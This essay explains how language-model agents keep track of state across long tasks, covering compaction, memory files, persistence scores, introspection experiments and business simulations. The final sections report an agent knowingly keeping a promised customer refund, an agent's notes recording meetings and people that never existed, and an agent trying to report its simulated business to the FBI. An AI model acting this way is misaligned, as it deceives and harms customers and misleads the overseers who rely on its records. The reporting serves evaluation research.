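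Long tasks also force developers to remove old material, because the context eventually reaches its token limit or they start paying for text that no longer helps (He, 2026, *Context engineering*). One remedy is to delete old tool results. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that starts at 100,000 input tokens by default, keeps the three most recent results and replaces each deleted one with a placeholder.

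Another remedy is compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says developers can keep the latest turns word for word and write their own instructions if the default summary drops something important. In Anthropic's example of client-side compaction, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000. The default instructions for this version are to record completed work, decisions, next steps and "any promises made to the user", but Anthropic considers it less suitable for tasks that require precise recall of early details or exact state across many variables.

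OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and isn't meant for people to read. A developer can't inspect it to see whether the details of a purchase survived, so they have to question the model or keep a separate record. Compaction can also change which tools the agent has. OpenAI's automatic version keeps tools that a developer added mid-conversation, but a developer who triggers compaction explicitly has to supply them again.

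Information that must outlast a session usually goes into files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, edit and delete files that the customer's program stores. An automatic instruction tells the model to check these files first and to assume that its context could disappear at any time. For software projects, Anthropic recommends keeping a progress log and a feature checklist, and having the agent mark a feature as complete only after testing it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context and relies on notes written by the user and notes written by Claude.

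### The whole agent as a recurrence

An agent of this kind has the same form as a recurrent network:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, xₜ)

The state sₜ consists of the context, which the model will read on its next call, and the stored files, which it reads only if something fetches them. The input xₜ is a new message or the result of a tool. In one step, F does the following:

1. The program adds xₜ to the context.
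2. The model reads the context and writes tokens, which may include requests to use tools.
3. The program carries out those requests, some of which change the files.
4. If the context is too long, the program clears or summarises part of it.

The model's weights stay fixed, as an LSTM's do after training. Because the software samples tokens, F gives probabilities for the next state rather than a single next state.

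This loop can preserve a fact indefinitely or lose it in a single step. If F maps two different histories to the same state, the agent can't tell them apart until new input provides information that distinguishes them.

### A printer ordered twice

Suppose an agent has €500 to equip an office and keeps no notes. It chooses a printer, orders it for €180 and starts looking for paper. The context then fills up, and the model writes a summary that mentions choosing the printer but not ordering it.

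| Moment | What the context contains | Actually left | Left according to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer chosen | "printer chosen, €180" | €500 | €500 |
| Printer ordered | the order and its confirmation | €320 | €320 |
| Summary written | "printer chosen, €180; next: buy printer and paper" | €320 | €500 |
| Next purchase | a second order and its confirmation | €140 | €320 |

A second agent could reach the limit just before ordering and be left with the same summary. Both agents would then order a printer next with the same probability p, though only the second should. If both histories are equally likely, the chance of acting correctly is ½ whatever p is, as at the junction of the T-maze. A more powerful network with the same summary would do no better.

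The shop still has the missing information, so the agent can tell the two cases apart by checking its order history before buying. A purchase log would also work, provided the agent reads it.

Deleting tool results would cause a different error. By default, Anthropic's software removes the result but keeps the agent's request, so the agent could see that it had tried to buy a printer but not whether the shop had accepted the order. Developers can prevent this by exempting the purchasing tool's results from deletion.

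### Are these agents "ontologically stateless"?

Files and summaries may not count as the agent's own state. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents remain "ontologically stateless" even with such additions, because using the model doesn't update it and a memory system only adds text to the next input. They therefore call memory "just another form of context".

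Perrier and Bennett ask whether we can identify an agent as the same one over time. Random sampling and small changes in wording can make a model act differently on the same record. Two agents may also share a model and part of a memory store, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. People and companies change too, but Perrier and Bennett argue that a person persists however others describe them and a company persists through reliable legal practices, while a language-model agent has no comparable foundation. They accept that memory makes agents more coherent. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes memory as an attempt to "simulate retention of state information".

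On the opposing view, the state belongs to the whole system. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines the lasting part of an agent as its identity record, its private memory, and a versioned body of code, prompts, tools and policies. The language model, the software that runs it and the host machine form a separate, replaceable part. Similarly, the figures in a spreadsheet remain in the saved workbook after the program closes.

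If state means whatever a system carries forward that can change its later outputs, the second view is right about the system. A purchase log that stops an agent from buying a second printer retains information rather than just simulating retention. Perrier and Bennett are right about the model, which keeps nothing between calls and relies on the software to supply earlier information again. Their later paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), also treats the system as having a state. It defines that state as the context, memory, policy settings and retrieved documents, and includes a function that updates it.

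But the model is less replaceable than the second view suggests. When a developer switches model families, the files and messages survive but the private reasoning doesn't, and the new model may act differently on the same notes. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* also requires more than storage for an agent to continue over time, namely a traceable line of versions and clear authority over changes. Without these, copying a memory folder and running both copies would leave two agents with an equal claim to the same past.

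### Facts that never appear together

What remains in dispute is whether stored facts reliably govern what the agent does. Perrier and Bennett's later paper proposes two scores for part of this question. Suppose the purchasing agent must respect three facts: it has already ordered a printer, it has €320 left, and it may use only approved suppliers. Over three calls, its software retrieves them like this:

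| Call | Order in context | Budget in context | Supplier rule in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes |

The agent could correctly answer one question about each fact, yet it never has all three when it makes a decision. The two scores divide the log into windows of several calls:

- **Weak persistence** is the share of windows in which every fact is active at some point.
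- **Strong persistence** is the share in which all the facts are active at the same point.

This window counts towards the weak score but not the strong one. The strong score cannot exceed the weak one, and a large gap suggests poor retrieval. The researchers developed the scores for the debate about machine consciousness, but evaluators can calculate them from logs without taking a side.

The scores depend on how evaluators define "active". Under the formal definition, a condition on memory is met if the entry exists in the store, but in the paper's example, a stored fact is inactive until the software retrieves it. The strong score is therefore informative only if each condition requires the fact to be in the model's input, and even then the model may ignore it.

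No experiment can decide whether to call a memory file part of the agent, but three could show how much the disagreement matters:

- Keep the memory and replace the model. The whole-system view predicts that the agent's commitments and budget will carry over.
- Keep the facts but reword the notes. If the agent's decisions change, Perrier and Bennett's worry is justified.
- Put all the relevant facts into every decision. The errors that remain can't be due to storage or retrieval.

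### Telling the causes apart

Experiments on self-tracking often report that an agent failed without establishing why. Four comparisons help to separate the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | restore a fact that the system no longer has | errors fall |
| Poor retrieval | put a fact that the system already stores into the next input | errors fall |
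| Training | train the same architecture further on the task | errors fall |
| Expressivity | look for weights that solve the task at this length, by proof or by training | a proof shows that none exist |

A failed run doesn't prove that the model has an expressivity limit. A failure can also have several causes at once. For example, a summary may omit one fact while the model fails to use another.

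### Did the model mean to say that?

An agent can learn from its transcript only if it recognises which words are its own. Jack Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked Claude models for a word related to a given sentence, put an unrelated word such as "bread" into their replies, and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

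Lindsey then repeated the test after adding a vector for "bread" to the models' activations at positions before the reply. The models now accepted the word as their own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. The text had not changed, so their judgement must have depended partly on earlier activations.

Normally the text determines everything in the key-value cache, but here the added vector also changed it. If the server deleted the cache and rebuilt it from the text alone, the model should disown the word again.

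This test measures whether a word matches what the model was likely to output, not whether the word was sampled from the model. Suppose a model gives "crooked" a probability of 40%. The software might sample that word, or a developer might insert it. The tokens and activations are the same in both cases, so the model can't distinguish them. A log of which tokens the software sampled would supply the missing information.

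In another experiment, Lindsey added a vector for a concept to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

Later researchers found the effect in other models but questioned its extent. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same 20% rate with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but performance collapsed when they reworded the question or made it multiple choice. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, found that open models could often detect that something was unusual but could not reliably say what, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

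Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed an earlier part of the conversation. The model's answers reported nothing unusual, although its internal layers contained signs of detection. When the researchers added an accurate explanation of how introspection could work in such a model, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to nearly 40%, with few extra false alarms. The model had enough information and computing power to report many injections, but rarely did so without the explanation.

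### Misled by its own answers

A model that recognises its earlier answers may still rely on them too much. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split up the instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and mathematics. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the full instructions at once.

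The researchers ran each task repeatedly to see whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. Scores in the best runs fell by roughly 15%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, so most of the loss was in consistency.

Further comparisons with two OpenAI models help to find the cause. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
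|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Splitting the instructions did little harm by itself, since the models did almost as well with all the pieces in one message as with the unsplit instructions. In the multi-turn versions, every piece was still in the context, yet repeating the pieces at the end recovered about half of the lost performance. This suggests that the models had partly failed to use information they already had.

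Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before they had all the requirements and then built on those premature answers. One could measure this effect directly by deleting the model's answers and leaving the user's messages unchanged. An expressivity limit is unlikely to explain this behavior, since the same networks solved the same tasks from a single message.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of earlier mistakes more directly. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model looked up new words and added their numbers to a running total. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

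The researchers then replaced the history with versions that contained different numbers of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, although each update required only the last total and the new words. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned in writing before each answer largely avoided it. Comparing histories of the same length separates the effect of earlier errors from that of a long context. Accuracy still fell over many turns when the history had no errors, so a long context also reduced accuracy.

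A bad entry in an agent's record leaves a wrong value and may also make the model more likely to produce further errors. If the software restores the correct total but leaves the old mistakes in the record, they may continue to influence the model.

### Elapsed time and remaining budget

A transcript doesn't normally show how much time has passed. If a user asks about a flight twice, the agent needs to know whether the second question came ten seconds or three hours after the first. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues (2025) collected people's judgements about when an agent should check again in 76 such scenarios and compared them with models' decisions after different amounts of elapsed time.

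Without timestamps, a model lacks the information it needs to work out how much time has passed. Even with them, no model scored above 65% on a normalised measure of agreement with people. Prompts that told models to consider the time helped little in most cases, while further training on the task worked better. These networks can easily subtract two timestamps, so the remaining errors seem to come from misjudging when elapsed time matters.

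The information an agent needs to track its budget is often already in its context. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied search agents with a fixed number of tool calls. Giving these agents a larger budget helped little on its own, because they did not take it into account. The researchers then added software that displayed the amounts used and remaining after every call. In one comparison, an agent with this display reached similar accuracy with about 40% fewer searches and at about 31% lower cost.

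The agents could have counted their own calls, which a transformer with suitable weights can do in one pass. The display therefore saved them a calculation rather than giving them new information. It may also have helped by reminding them that a limit existed. Testing a reminder without numbers would show how much of the gain came from the reminder alone.

An agent with the correct state in its context still has to apply that state to its next decision, as in the locked-files task of Mouseli and Moayedi.

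### Running a shop

Long business simulations combine all these demands. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 to run a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agents ordered stock by email, set prices and restocked the machine over up to 2,000 messages. In the main tests, they saw only the latest 30,000 tokens but could keep notes and search a database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net worth averaged $2,218 over five runs, with a low of $476. A person who played once reached $844.

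In one failed run, the agent tried to restock the machine with goods that had not yet arrived. It then decided that the business had failed, declared it closed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. It could have used its inventory tool to check whether the goods had arrived.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when agents failed and when their context filled up, and concluded that memory limits did not explain the failures. This is only indirect evidence, because losing a single fact from the context can cause a failure much later. A better test would restart a failed run twice from just before its first mistake, once with the complete history in the context and once with the current inventory.

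Newer models earn more. In November 2025 Andon Labs, the company behind the test, released a harder version that lasts a simulated year, with the model again starting with $500. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with an average of $4,967, and in February 2026 Opus 4.6 reached $8,018. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The final balance depends on pricing and negotiation as well as self-tracking, so a higher one doesn't show that a model keeps better records.

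Stored notes can also preserve false events. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a Claude agent running a real shop in Anthropic's office described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Restoring such notes would not correct the agent's record, and only comparing them with messages or other independent logs could reveal the error.

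Opus 4.6 also broke a promise that it had recorded correctly. Andon Labs reported that, during a simulated year, the model promised a customer a $3.50 refund. The model later acknowledged in its reasoning that it had promised the refund and not paid it, but decided to keep the money, so a better memory would not have prevented this. To distinguish such cases from forgetting, evaluators can ask the agent to list its outstanding promises before it acts, then compare the list with what it does.
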